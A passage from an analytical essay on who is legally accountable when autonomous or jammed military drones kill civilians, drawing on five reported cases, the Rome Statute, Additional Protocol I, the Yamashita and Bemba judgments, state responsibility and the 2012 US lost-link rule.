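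This is the only one of the five cases in which, by the official account, a drone lost a control link that was meant to work and then completed its attack alone. The SBU says the fallback was to continue to a target that people had already chosen. The case is fairly favourable for the accountability chain because the targets were bombers parked on military airfields. The authorisation was therefore unlikely to go out of date in the last minute of flight, and few civilians would have been nearby. Following a planned route to a parked aircraft is also much simpler than hunting for trucks, as the drone in the imagined mission does.

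All of this relies on the claims of one side in the war. The SBU did not say how many drones lost their signal, and nobody outside it has flight logs to check. Its published footage is of limited help because it mainly shows flights on which the link was working. The damage figures are also inconclusive. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, with around 10 destroyed. The gap could come from misses by the onboard guidance, misses by pilots, or wartime exaggeration.

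President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed responsibility for the attack the same day and said it had taken more than eighteen months to prepare. Russia's defence ministry called it terrorism and reported no casualties. A government that has embarrassed its enemy without killing bystanders has every reason to come forward, so the case shows little about what would have happened if one of the drones that lost its signal had flown into a block of flats.

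### Libya, 2020: one sentence about a data link

For several years, the best-known evidence that an autonomous weapon had attacked people was a short passage in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel described how, in 2020, forces of Libya's internationally recognised government pursued retreating fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, had hunted the fighters down and "remotely engaged" them. Most of the attention went to the panel's next statement, that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

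This describes a capability clearly, but it does not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked without a link. A quadcopter that can work without a link may also have a pilot, and "remotely engaged" fits a piloted attack better than an unpiloted one. The panel also named the Kargu-2 as one example among several weapons in the same pursuit, so the reader can't tell which weapon hit whom. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the episode as a suggestion of possible autonomous use, with no confirmed deaths.

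However, the chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious motive to say so once newspapers around the world were calling the drone a killer robot, just as it had earlier had a motive to advertise the drone's autonomy.

Part of the difficulty is that the panel was monitoring the arms embargo on Libya, so what mattered was how the Kargu-2 had got there and who had sent it. The panel could trace a breach of the embargo without knowing who launched a particular drone, in what mode, or on whose orders. The passage gives only a rough answer to the first of the five questions and almost none to the others.

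### Near Bakhmut, about 2024: ten drones and a salesman

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an article headed *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. The Oxford Internet Institute, one of whose professors commented in the article, summarises it more cautiously than the headline does, saying that a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told the magazine a test took place two years earlier. The German broadcaster ntv also treats the killings as a claim. Its article, *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), says in its title only that AI "is said to have" killed soldiers.

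The account of this case comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center and supplied the technology. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* (2026) gives the fullest version. He said a Ukrainian unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres to the front, which took around ten minutes. There they switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The unit had no connection to the drones and no video, but Kokhanovskyy said it knew that anything found in that area would die. Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones, which found, in his words, a couple of soldiers and a truck.

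Accounts differ on whether the drones had a working communications link after launch. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their link before they began to search. Kokhanovskyy's own description is consistent with the drones having had no working link from launch. In that case the unit made its last decision at take-off, whereas a link that worked on the way out would have given an operator about ten more minutes to call the drones back, for example on seeing an ambulance on the road.

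The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal places the test in about mid-2024, which fits "two years ago". But HuffPost Greece and Glavcom place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and the main Ukrainian counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. By mid-2024 the Ukrainians were mostly defending Chasiv Yar. The accounts would be consistent if the test took place during a local counterattack, but Kokhanovskyy may also have misremembered, since he did not oversee the test himself.

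The evidence for the deaths is thin. No recording of the attacks exists, and the unit inferred the deaths from later footage from piloted drones, on a stretch of front where shells, mines and ordinary drones were constantly killing people. Ten drones account for only one truck and a couple of soldiers, and nobody has publicly explained what happened to the rest. Several may have gone for the same target, crashed, or hit something that the later flights didn't find. An inquiry into distinction would need to ask about these missing drones first.

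No account names the officer who approved the test. According to Glavcom, the Ukrainian defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this was why the technology went no further. If the ban already applied at the time, either someone granted an exception or a unit broke the rules with a contractor's help. Kyiv has not confirmed that the test happened. Small Wars Journal says it is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person.

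That position may be softening. Kokhanovskyy said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, which would benefit companies like his. He was speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy had organised. He sells autonomous drones, was describing how well one worked, and is the only named source. The story could still be true, and he had some reason to keep quiet about a test that may have broken the rules.

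### Zaporizhzhia, 2026: wreckage without an antenna

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* takes these details from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told The New York Times that no one was steering the drone and that its software had picked the precise target.

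Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, reports that the drone belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. They were Molniya drones, with cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. Their experts could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and said the code showed what kinds of objects it had learned to recognise and attack.

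These findings vary in strength. As Rzeczpospolita notes, a missing antenna alone does not prove that a drone picks its own targets, because it might fly to a programmed point. Radio silence does not prove it either, because a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would also have no antenna and transmit nothing. Russia flies some Molniya drones that way, but investigators would then expect to find a spool of fibre, and the accounts mention none. The computer and camera could be used only for navigation. The target-recognition code is much stronger evidence, but outsiders have to trust the Ukrainian experts who read it and reported what it contained.

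The reports also leave unclear which wreckage supports which claim. Officials showed the reporters two unexploded drones, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product. Meduza's account suggests that both drones came from the fatal attack, while Rzeczpospolita says they came from earlier ones. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) states the conclusion as fact in its title. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, was more cautious. She told the newspaper that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system. She called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI.

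Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, a person still made the most important choice. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone towards a specific petrol station. According to the experts, the software then searched for something to hit there, probably propane tanks. Whether the drone "chose its own target" depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. If it was the station, the weapon looks rather like a semi-autonomous one that picked its own aiming point. If the software would have attacked propane tanks wherever it found them, the weapon was autonomous.

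This matters more than the computer does in deciding who answers. A petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military objective if, for example, it fuels an army's vehicles. Whoever programmed the flight needed a good reason, before launch, to believe this station was a military objective, and needed to consider what an explosion among propane tanks would do to people filling their cars. An investigator could ask that person about both without examining the drone's code. Local services also told the newspaper that Russian drones had been targeting petrol stations, fuel distributors and propane tanks as well as military sites. If so, the decision to target them probably came from someone well above the operator. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If that is true, people also decided to use an inhabited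 city as a test range.

The software's role is harder to judge because the drone missed. The software may have misidentified the wall as a tank, or it may have identified the tank correctly and flown the drone badly. It would be hard to tell which from the wreckage alone.

Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave investigators little evidence, since there are no operator logs or video. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, because some drones failed to explode and their modules weren't encrypted, but investigators shouldn't count on either happening again. The attacked side also holds the evidence, whereas in Kunduz the attacking side held it, and components are easier to identify from it than people. Nvidia says that it makes the Jetson Orin computer for civilian uses and doesn't sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three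 Ukrainians*, notes that resale markets supply it anyway. Investigators can therefore trace the computer to its manufacturer and perhaps to a reseller. None of the accounts identifies the officer who approved the flight or reports that anyone in Russia has answered for it.

Meduza also mentions that Ukraine is running its own trials. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times in July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. This is hard to reconcile with the official position that such weapons are off limits, unless the ministry does not count testing in combat as use.

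### The five cases side by side

| Case | Link | Who authorised what | What the weapon chose | Record | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Data link lost, voice radio working | US special forces commander, a strike on a different building | Nothing: the crew chose the hospital by mistake | Detailed, held by the attacker, published with redactions | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted |
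| Libya, 2020 | Not needed, according to the UN panel; whether the drones used one is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A short passage in an embargo report | Nobody, for any particular attack |
| Russian airfields, 2025 | Lost on some drones, according to the SBU | Ukraine's leadership, attacks on bombers | Probably nothing beyond the final approach | The SBU's statements and selected video | Ukraine's president claimed the attack |
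| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Cut in flight or absent from launch | An unnamed unit, attacks on anything in an area | A truck and a couple of soldiers, according to the drone maker | None of the attacks, only a later look from the air | Nobody |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Never fitted, according to Ukrainian experts | Unnamed Russian operators, a flight to a petrol station | Probably propane tanks at the station, which it missed | Wreckage and code, held by the attacked side | Nobody, as far as is known |

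None of the five cases matches the imagined mission, in which a supervised drone loses its link and then searches for a new target. At Kunduz, people kept aiming, and at the airfields the drones reportedly continued to targets that people had picked. The other three are reports about weapons that had no link or could operate without one. They are relevant to what software may be allowed to attack, but provide little evidence about what happens when a supervisor is suddenly cut off. Writers overstate these reports when they cite them as examples of jamming causing a drone to act without supervision.

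Such attacks may still have happened without being reported. If a drone loses contact with its pilot ten seconds before hitting a civilian car, the unit that launched it may be the only party that knows contact was lost, and it has little reason to say so. The public cases came to light because somebody wanted to tell the story or had a duty to investigate. Onboard guidance is now common in Ukraine, so unreported cases are quite likely, at least those in which the drone continues to a target that a pilot had marked.

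Autonomy also explains less about the missing names than it seems to. The public does not know who approved the attacks in Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, but the forces that launched the drones presumably do, or could find out by asking. A radio link to the drones would not have made those names public. At Kunduz, the names and decisions came out partly because the US military ordered an investigation and published most of it.

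## Is a commander answerable for an attack that could not be seen or stopped?

In the imagined mission, the commander approved the attack in writing, marking the area and allowing an hour. But holding the commander responsible also requires showing that they broke a rule. A war crime would be hard to prove. It would be easier to show that the commander took too few precautions, at least if they expected the jamming, but that failure is not in itself a crime. The state may be liable even if no individual is, though the farmer's family would probably struggle to collect compensation.

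### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. The commander approved an attack on military vehicles, so a prosecutor has to show why that approval makes the commander criminally responsible for the attack on the farmer's truck.

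It isn't certain that the commander, in law, attacked the truck. Bo's 2025 essay *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta's doubt about whether an attack caused by an AI system's failure counts as an act of the user or commander. Many courts would probably accept that it does, because the commander set the drone going, much as a gunner fires a shell. But a gunner chooses where the shell will land, while the commander chose only a type of vehicle and an area.

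The commander's state of mind is a bigger obstacle. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". A commander who sends out a drone to kill farmers is guilty whether or not the communications link holds. Bo and colleagues say the same of a commander who is practically certain that civilians will die. Nobody is criminally responsible for unforeseeable behaviour by the weapon. The commander in the mission believed that the drone would find military vehicles, and an honest mistake of that kind normally defeats the charge.

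Suppose instead that the commander had read the test results, knew that the software sometimes mistook farm trucks for military ones, expected the jamming and approved the flight anyway. Lawyers in common-law countries call this recklessness, which means foreseeing an unjustified risk and taking it. Civil-law countries have a similar concept, dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees the bad outcome and accepts it. Neither term appears in Article 30. According to Bo and colleagues, many scholars have concluded that the article excludes recklessness, but whether it covers dolus eventualis is still disputed.

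Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for the equivalent crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and international tribunals read that word as including recklessness, so the same reckless commander might be convicted in a national court that applies the Protocol but acquitted at the ICC. However, prosecutors under the Protocol must also show that the attack caused death or injury, which the ICC doesn't require.

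Whether a commander is risking civilian harm or is practically certain of it also depends on how many drones the commander sends. Suppose the commander knows that the software picks a civilian vehicle on one flight in five. With one drone, the risk is 20%. With twenty, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, if the errors are independent. The commander can then be practically certain that the plan will hit civilians without knowing which drone will do it. A defence lawyer would answer that the commander aimed every flight at military targets and that a court should judge each one separately. No court has had to decide this, but the question would arise if a jammer cut the links to twenty drones at once.

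The weapon's manual may make it easier to prove what the commander knew. Commanders are entitled to assume that testers and reviewers did their jobs, and the legal review of a new weapon usually feeds into its manual. Bo and colleagues point out that using a weapon outside the conditions in the manual can be evidence of intent or knowledge. If the drone's manual warned against unsupervised searches in farmland, that warning could be used as evidence that the commander knew the risk. Carelessness alone is not enough under either treaty, but some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others leave negligence to military discipline.

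If the operator had seen the farmer's truck while the link worked and let the drone continue towards it, a prosecutor might argue that failing to stop an attack amounts to committing one. The law on this is unsettled. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, but the countries negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule on failures to act, so they left it out. After the jamming, the operator could do nothing, and criminal law doesn't normally punish people for failing to do the impossible.

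A prosecutor would therefore look at the earlier decision to launch the drone with that fallback setting when jamming was likely. Courts in many countries treat drivers who fall asleep at the wheel similarly. A sleeping driver can't steer, so the fault lies in having driven on while tired. Bo expects the law of war crimes to shift towards punishing poor supervision and the taking of foreseeable risks, because AI increasingly leaves people with the job of supervising. Punishing poor supervision would help only with the first twenty minutes of the mission, so a prosecutor would need the law to punish risk-taking to cover the last ten.

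The developers who wrote the fallback would be even harder to convict. The most likely charge is aiding and abetting, which under the Rome Statute requires acting "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers disagree about how much this requires beyond knowledge, but a programmer who hoped the software would work plainly had no such purpose. If the programmer finished the work in peacetime, the prosecutor would also have to connect it to an armed conflict that had not yet begun.

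### Can a drone be a subordinate?

Command responsibility looks more promising because it doesn't require the commander to have intended anything. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their command. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or had information that should have alerted them to it, and failed to take all feasible measures within their power. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally liable on similar terms.

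| What Article 28 requires | If the operator is the subordinate | If the drone is the subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Effective command and control | Present, if the commander can give the operator orders | Doubtful with a link, absent without one |
| A crime by the subordinate | Only if the operator had a guilty mind | None, because software has no mind to be guilty |
| A crime that resulted from poor control | Possible, if closer supervision would have stopped the operator | Hard to show, because nobody could supervise the drone after the jamming |
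| A commander who knew or should have known | Shown by reports on the operator's conduct | Shown by test results and reports of earlier errors |
| A failure to take all necessary and reasonable measures | Failing to supervise, replace or discipline the operator | Failing to change the settings or ground the drone, which nobody can punish |

The operator in the mission launched a drone at what looked like a lawful target and committed no crime, so command responsibility cannot apply unless the drone itself counts as a subordinate. Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers think it could, because a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles that with a soldier. Others reply that a commander answers only for chargeable offences, which require a guilty mind. The reply is more convincing, because the Rome Statute covers only natural persons and, under the UN expert group's principles,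 states should not anthropomorphise these weapons.

Buchan and Tsagourias, two lawyers whom Bo and colleagues cite, take a more generous view. They argue that a commander can keep effective control of an autonomous system by monitoring it constantly in real time, with the ability to change its instructions or abort. In the mission, all of this depended on the radio, so even on their view the drone stopped being a subordinate, if it ever was one, when the jamming began.

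Gerald Mako writes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that command responsibility was designed for human hierarchies and fails for autonomous weapons. But later in the same article he calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that a system was likely to commit violations and did not take reasonable steps. A commander who fields a weapon with known, serious defects deserves punishment for choosing a bad weapon, but command responsibility as the treaties define it concerns failing to control people. A state could make the choice of weapon a separate offence.

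Command responsibility would apply normally if people committed crimes while communications were jammed. Suppose that operators in the commander's unit routinely set the drones to attack any vehicle, and the commander never asked what happened on flights that lost contact. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal required that the commander have information giving notice of crimes. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard may go further and cover a commander who would have found out by doing the job properly. After a few flights had lost contact and farmers had been killed, a commander who still didn't ask for reports would risk criminal liability as well as more deaths.

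### Two commanders far from their troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, shortly before American troops landed. Over the following months, Japanese forces killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. After the surrender, an American military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control his men. He argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications and cut him off from his troops, and that he had not known of the atrocities and could not have stopped them. The commission concluded that he must have known of crimes on such a scale, and sentenced him to hang.

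Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the US Supreme Court. A law report reproduced by PHDN, a French history site, records that Chief Justice Stone delivered the Court's opinion on 4 February 1946 and that Justices Murphy and Rutledge dissented. Stone held that the law of war obliges commanders to take the measures within their power and appropriate in the circumstances to control their troops. He did not decide whether Yamashita could have done more, and the Court left the evidence, including the evidence about communications, to the commission. The Court ruled only that the duty exists and limited it to what the commander has the power to do, although the case is often remembered as proof that losing contact is no excuse.

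Murphy objected that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his army, and had then charged him with losing control. Rutledge, also dissenting, argued mainly that the trial was unfair, partly because it used hearsay. The army hanged Yamashita less than three weeks after the judgment.

Murphy's objection applies quite well to drones, since an army that jams a drone and then prosecutes the commander for losing control of it would be doing something similar. But Yamashita had to command the army he was given, with whatever communications survived. The drone's commander chose a weapon that would keep searching for targets without a link, and in a war like Ukraine's, jamming is to be expected. Soldiers who lose touch with headquarters also remain answerable for what they do, so the question at Yamashita's trial was whether their general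 was guilty as well. If the commander doesn't answer for a drone that has lost its link, perhaps nobody does.

The more recent case concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese armed movement and sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002. According to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018), trial judges convicted him in March 2016 of murder, rape and pillaging by those troops, as a person effectively acting as a military commander. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018).

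The majority gave two main reasons, according to the ICC. The trial judges had convicted Bemba of some acts outside the charges. They had also made serious errors in deciding whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures, partly because they gave too little weight to how hard it was for him, "as a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country", to investigate and prosecute crimes.

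That phrase wouldn't help the drone's commander much, though a defence lawyer would certainly cite it. Bemba's communications had not failed, and the trial judges found that he could reach his officers by radio and satellite phone. The majority gave weight to the limits on running an inquiry in a foreign country, which affect what a commander can do after a crime. The drone's commander made the decisions that mattered before the flight, at a desk, with no such limits.

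Another passage from the judgment could be more useful to the defence. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), a blog post, quotes the majority's statement that nobody can fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". The majority were discussing independent inquiries, which a commander must not interfere with. The same reasoning could protect a commander who ordered every drone to fly home on losing its link, if one kept searching because of a hidden fault. That seems fair, provided the commander had no reason to suspect the fault.

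It is uncertain how far later judges will follow the majority. The acquittal drew harsh criticism, including from within the appeal panel, according to a 2018 commentary for International Justice Monitor. One expert, writing in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, argues that the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 should set high expectations and that the majority "placed the bar quite low".

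### When is "we could not stop it" an excuse?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions that attackers must take, and it suits the drone case much better than the criminal rules do. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, and many states add that this depends on the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

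After the jamming, the duty to cancel does little to help the farmer's family. Nobody could call off the attack, and nobody saw the truck, so it never became apparent to anyone that the target was civilian. If this were Article 57's only duty, a commander could avoid it by choosing weapons that no one can watch.

But the word "feasible" also applies to planning. Before launch, the commander could perhaps have used a fibre-optic drone, marked a smaller area, allowed fifteen minutes instead of an hour, waited for a scout's report or set the drone to return when its link failed. Each of these might have been practicable while the commander had working communications and could take advice.

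The chance of jamming affects how much harm a commander should expect from an attack. Suppose that the software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in 10% of encounters, and that an operator with a working link catches four out of five of those mistakes. With a reliable link, the risk to each civilian truck is 2%. If there is a 70% chance that the link will be down, the risk is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10%, or 7.6%, nearly four times as high. A commander who knows about the jamming but still assumes a 2% risk has not done everything feasible to assess the attack. The commander should also use the 7.6% figure when judging proportionality, because that judgement depends on the expected harm.

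This doesn't make it unlawful to launch a drone that will probably lose its link. Fibre-optic drones may be unavailable or out of range, and a drone that turns back may leave an enemy column free to shell a village. Armies also lawfully fire shells that nobody can recall. The fair test is whether the plan would have been acceptable if everyone had known that no operator would be watching. A plan to attack a column of tanks in an empty desert may well pass that test, but a plan to attack trucks in farmland at harvest time probably fails it. The commander is therefore excused for not recalling the drone when recall wasn't feasible, but not for a plan that relied on a recall the commander didn't expect to be possible.

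Lawyers could still dispute several steps in this reasoning. Bo and colleagues ask whether, when nobody knows in advance which object the weapon will hit, a commander must verify a specific target, a type of target, or everything in the area that might trigger the sensors. Verifying everything would protect the farmer best, because the commander would have to ask what else in the area looks like a military truck. A tank is military by nature, so software can largely identify it as a military objective by its shape. An ordinary truck becomes a military objective through its use, which a camera may not reveal. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that people, and objects normally used by civilians, are civilian. But states disagree about how much doubt is needed, and not all accept the rule as binding on everyone.

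Timing is also disputed, because some of the duties in Article 57 concern attacks and the Protocol doesn't specify exactly when an attack begins. If it begins when the drone picks a target, the commander could claim that no attack was under way when the operator launched the drone. This reading is hard to accept, since the article covers those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The article also requires constant care in all military operations, a duty that on a broad interpretation extends back to the people who programmed the drone.

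A commander who fails to take the required precautions has broken the law of war but has not necessarily committed a crime. Neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute makes that failure a war crime in itself, although a prosecutor can use it as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians. The likely results are a disciplinary hearing and a claim against the state.

### A state can be liable without a culprit

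In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles that set out when a state is responsible for its agents' breaches of international law. Lawyers widely regard the articles as reflecting customary law, though they are not a treaty. Soldiers are organs of the state, and the state remains responsible for their conduct even when they exceed their orders.

The family would not have to identify a guilty person. Suppose the reviewers approved the drone on test results from open desert, the trainers never mentioned farm vehicles, and the commander reasonably relied on both. Each of them did a slightly inadequate job, and a criminal court would acquit them all. Taken together, their shortcomings may show that the state did not do everything feasible to spare civilians. For this reason, Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as collective. They also think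 states may have to set up a proper chain of command and control for autonomous weapons, with new roles if necessary.

Mako thinks it is difficult to attribute a weapon's unpredictable behaviour to a state under these rules. That seems overstated for a military drone, because soldiers launched it and their conduct counts as the state's. But a state isn't normally responsible for what a private software company does unless the company acts on its instructions or under its control. The state is still responsible for its own failures, such as fielding the company's product without the legal review that Article 36 requires.

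It is less clear whether a mistaken strike breaches any obligation. Under the Protocol, civilians "shall not be the object of attack", which some lawyers read as prohibiting only deliberate attacks. The United States maintains that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunction. The two positions are closer than they look, because the Swiss statement still refers to unlawful acts. The countries disagree on whether a malfunction can make a strike unlawful when everyone took proper care. If the commander ignored the risk of jamming, this disagreement hardly matters, because the commander had breached Article 57 before the malfunction.

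In theory, the state then owes full reparation. The family usually can't claim it directly, because these rules operate between states and the claim belongs first to an injured state. If a state's drone killed one of that state's own citizens while defending the country, no foreign state has been injured. Other states could still object, because states owe some obligations to the whole international community, but they rarely have much reason to.

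National courts offer the family little more. Mako notes that state immunity often blocks such claims, and that families who get past it may find the weapon's design and training data classified. States don't have to publish their weapon reviews either, so outsiders may never learn that a review was poor. International courts can hear cases only if the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction, and the cases are slow. The International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible in 2005 for its forces' conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but did not set the compensation of $325 million until 2022.

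### Does the law have a gap?

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argues that people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for what it does because they decided to use it in those conditions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) disputes this in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He argues that once jamming cuts off a drone, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards, and only what people did before launch is relevant to liability. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander whose weapon "kills unforeseeably in an unobserved window" is unlikely to be prosecuted.

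The prediction is probably right, but largely because it is limited to deaths caused "unforeseeably". Criminal law does not punish a death that nobody could foresee, whatever the weapon, even a rifle. The special danger of an unobserved attack is that a commander can pass off a foreseeable death as unforeseeable, because there is no video to disprove the claim. Investigators can still check the claim against records kept on the ground, including test results and local reports of jamming, and can often work out what the commander should have expected.

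Castellanos-Jankiewicz also asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators had selected a category of target and no particular victim. Artillery officers also seldom know whom their shells will kill, and the legal question is whether they were aiming at a military objective. His argument about commanders who take risks is stronger. If Article 30 excludes recklessness, a commander can knowingly risk farmers' lives and remain outside the ICC's reach. Schmitt's principle identifies who should answer for taking that risk, but it doesn't establish an offence with which to charge them.

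The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that such gaps in responsibility are not new. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it is a tank, commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile goes astray. Heller thinks autonomous weapons would create a problem only if they widened the gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

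Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that anyone has to tolerate it. She doubts the comparison with human soldiers, partly because militaries lack good statistics on how often people get targets wrong. She also argues that targeting errors tend to be linked. A mislabelled image, a vague briefing and a hurried approval may contribute to the same death, and calling the result a "mistake" can hide the fact that the system regularly produces such mistakes. Heller is right that a human pilot who made the drone's error would probably go free as well, but he is comparing verdicts, and an inquiry could at least ask the pilot what the truck had looked like.

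It is hard to say how courts would resolve these questions. As of 2025, Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution over an attack with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. She attributes the general shortage of cases about unlawful attacks partly to laws aimed mainly at intended harm and partly to a lack of political will, which new rules on autonomous weapons would not fix.

A simpler proposal is to name one person in advance who will answer for each use of an autonomous weapon. Bo and colleagues describe a similar legal view, that the law of war requires a single person, such as the commander, to be responsible for the decision to use the weapon and for all the judgements that go with it. Others see compliance as a task shared across the chain of command. Someone who must answer for a flight has a reason to ask, before launch, what the drone does when its link fails. Naming one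 person would also make it harder for everyone involved to blame those who acted before them.

The named commander risks taking the blame for other people's decisions. Bo cites aviation research which found that pilots stayed responsible for flights even as control shifted to automated systems, so the nearest human was blamed for the technology's failures. Criminal punishment on that basis would be unjust, and Article 30 does not allow it. A named commander could reasonably have to explain the decision to an inquiry, hand over the records and risk losing the command, but a court would still need proof of the commander's own fault to convict. If the developers had given the commander a false answer about the fallback, the inquiry could question them next.

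## What do military rules and treaty drafts require when communications fail?

Courts examine a drone's fallback setting only after someone has died, but a government can act earlier by forbidding its forces to field drones that search for new targets once the communications link has failed. The United States included a similar rule for some of its drones in a 2012 policy, but the 2023 version omits the sentence containing it. There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, though in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument.

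### The lost-link rule of 2012

The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would attack only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected. This rule would cover an armed drone whose operator picks each target.

The rule covered degraded communications as well as lost ones, so it applied even if the operator still had a clear picture and only the commands were failing. Because it governed design, commanders could not treat it as optional, and the same directive required regional commanders to get senior approval before modifying weapons to get around it. The rule excluded only one of the five fallbacks described earlier, the search for a new target. A drone could still hold, return, land or fly on to the truck its operator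 had picked. The rule did not address what should happen if the operator's choice of target became outdated, for example because the truck's crew had climbed out to surrender.

It also allowed exceptions. A semi-autonomous weapon that met the rule went through ordinary procurement, while one that didn't had to go through senior review by three officials. In practice, the rule decided who had to approve the design.

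### Two drones with the same software

Suppose the army approves a drone as semi-autonomous. An operator selects a military truck on the screen, then jamming cuts the link and the truck disappears behind a barn. If a farmer's truck comes out on the other side, the 2012 rule prohibits the drone from selecting it as a replacement target.

The army approves the second drone as autonomous, and an operator sends it to search a marked area for military vehicles. Jamming cuts its link too. It finds the farmer's truck, mistakes it for a military one and attacks. The lost-link rule does not apply, because it covers only semi-autonomous weapons. The farmer is therefore safer from the semi-autonomous drone, even though both run the same software. If senior officials approved the autonomous drone's design and it is still within its time limit, policy allows it to keep searching, but the strike is still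 an error.

This makes some sense, because nobody relied on the second drone's operator to choose its targets, so losing the operator removes less of what the officials assumed when they approved the drone. But they may well have assumed that someone would be watching and could stop it, as in the imagined mission, and the lost-link rule did nothing to ensure this.

Even senior officers mistakenly believed that the policy required a human in the loop. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said so in February 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* later described him as "simply wrong".

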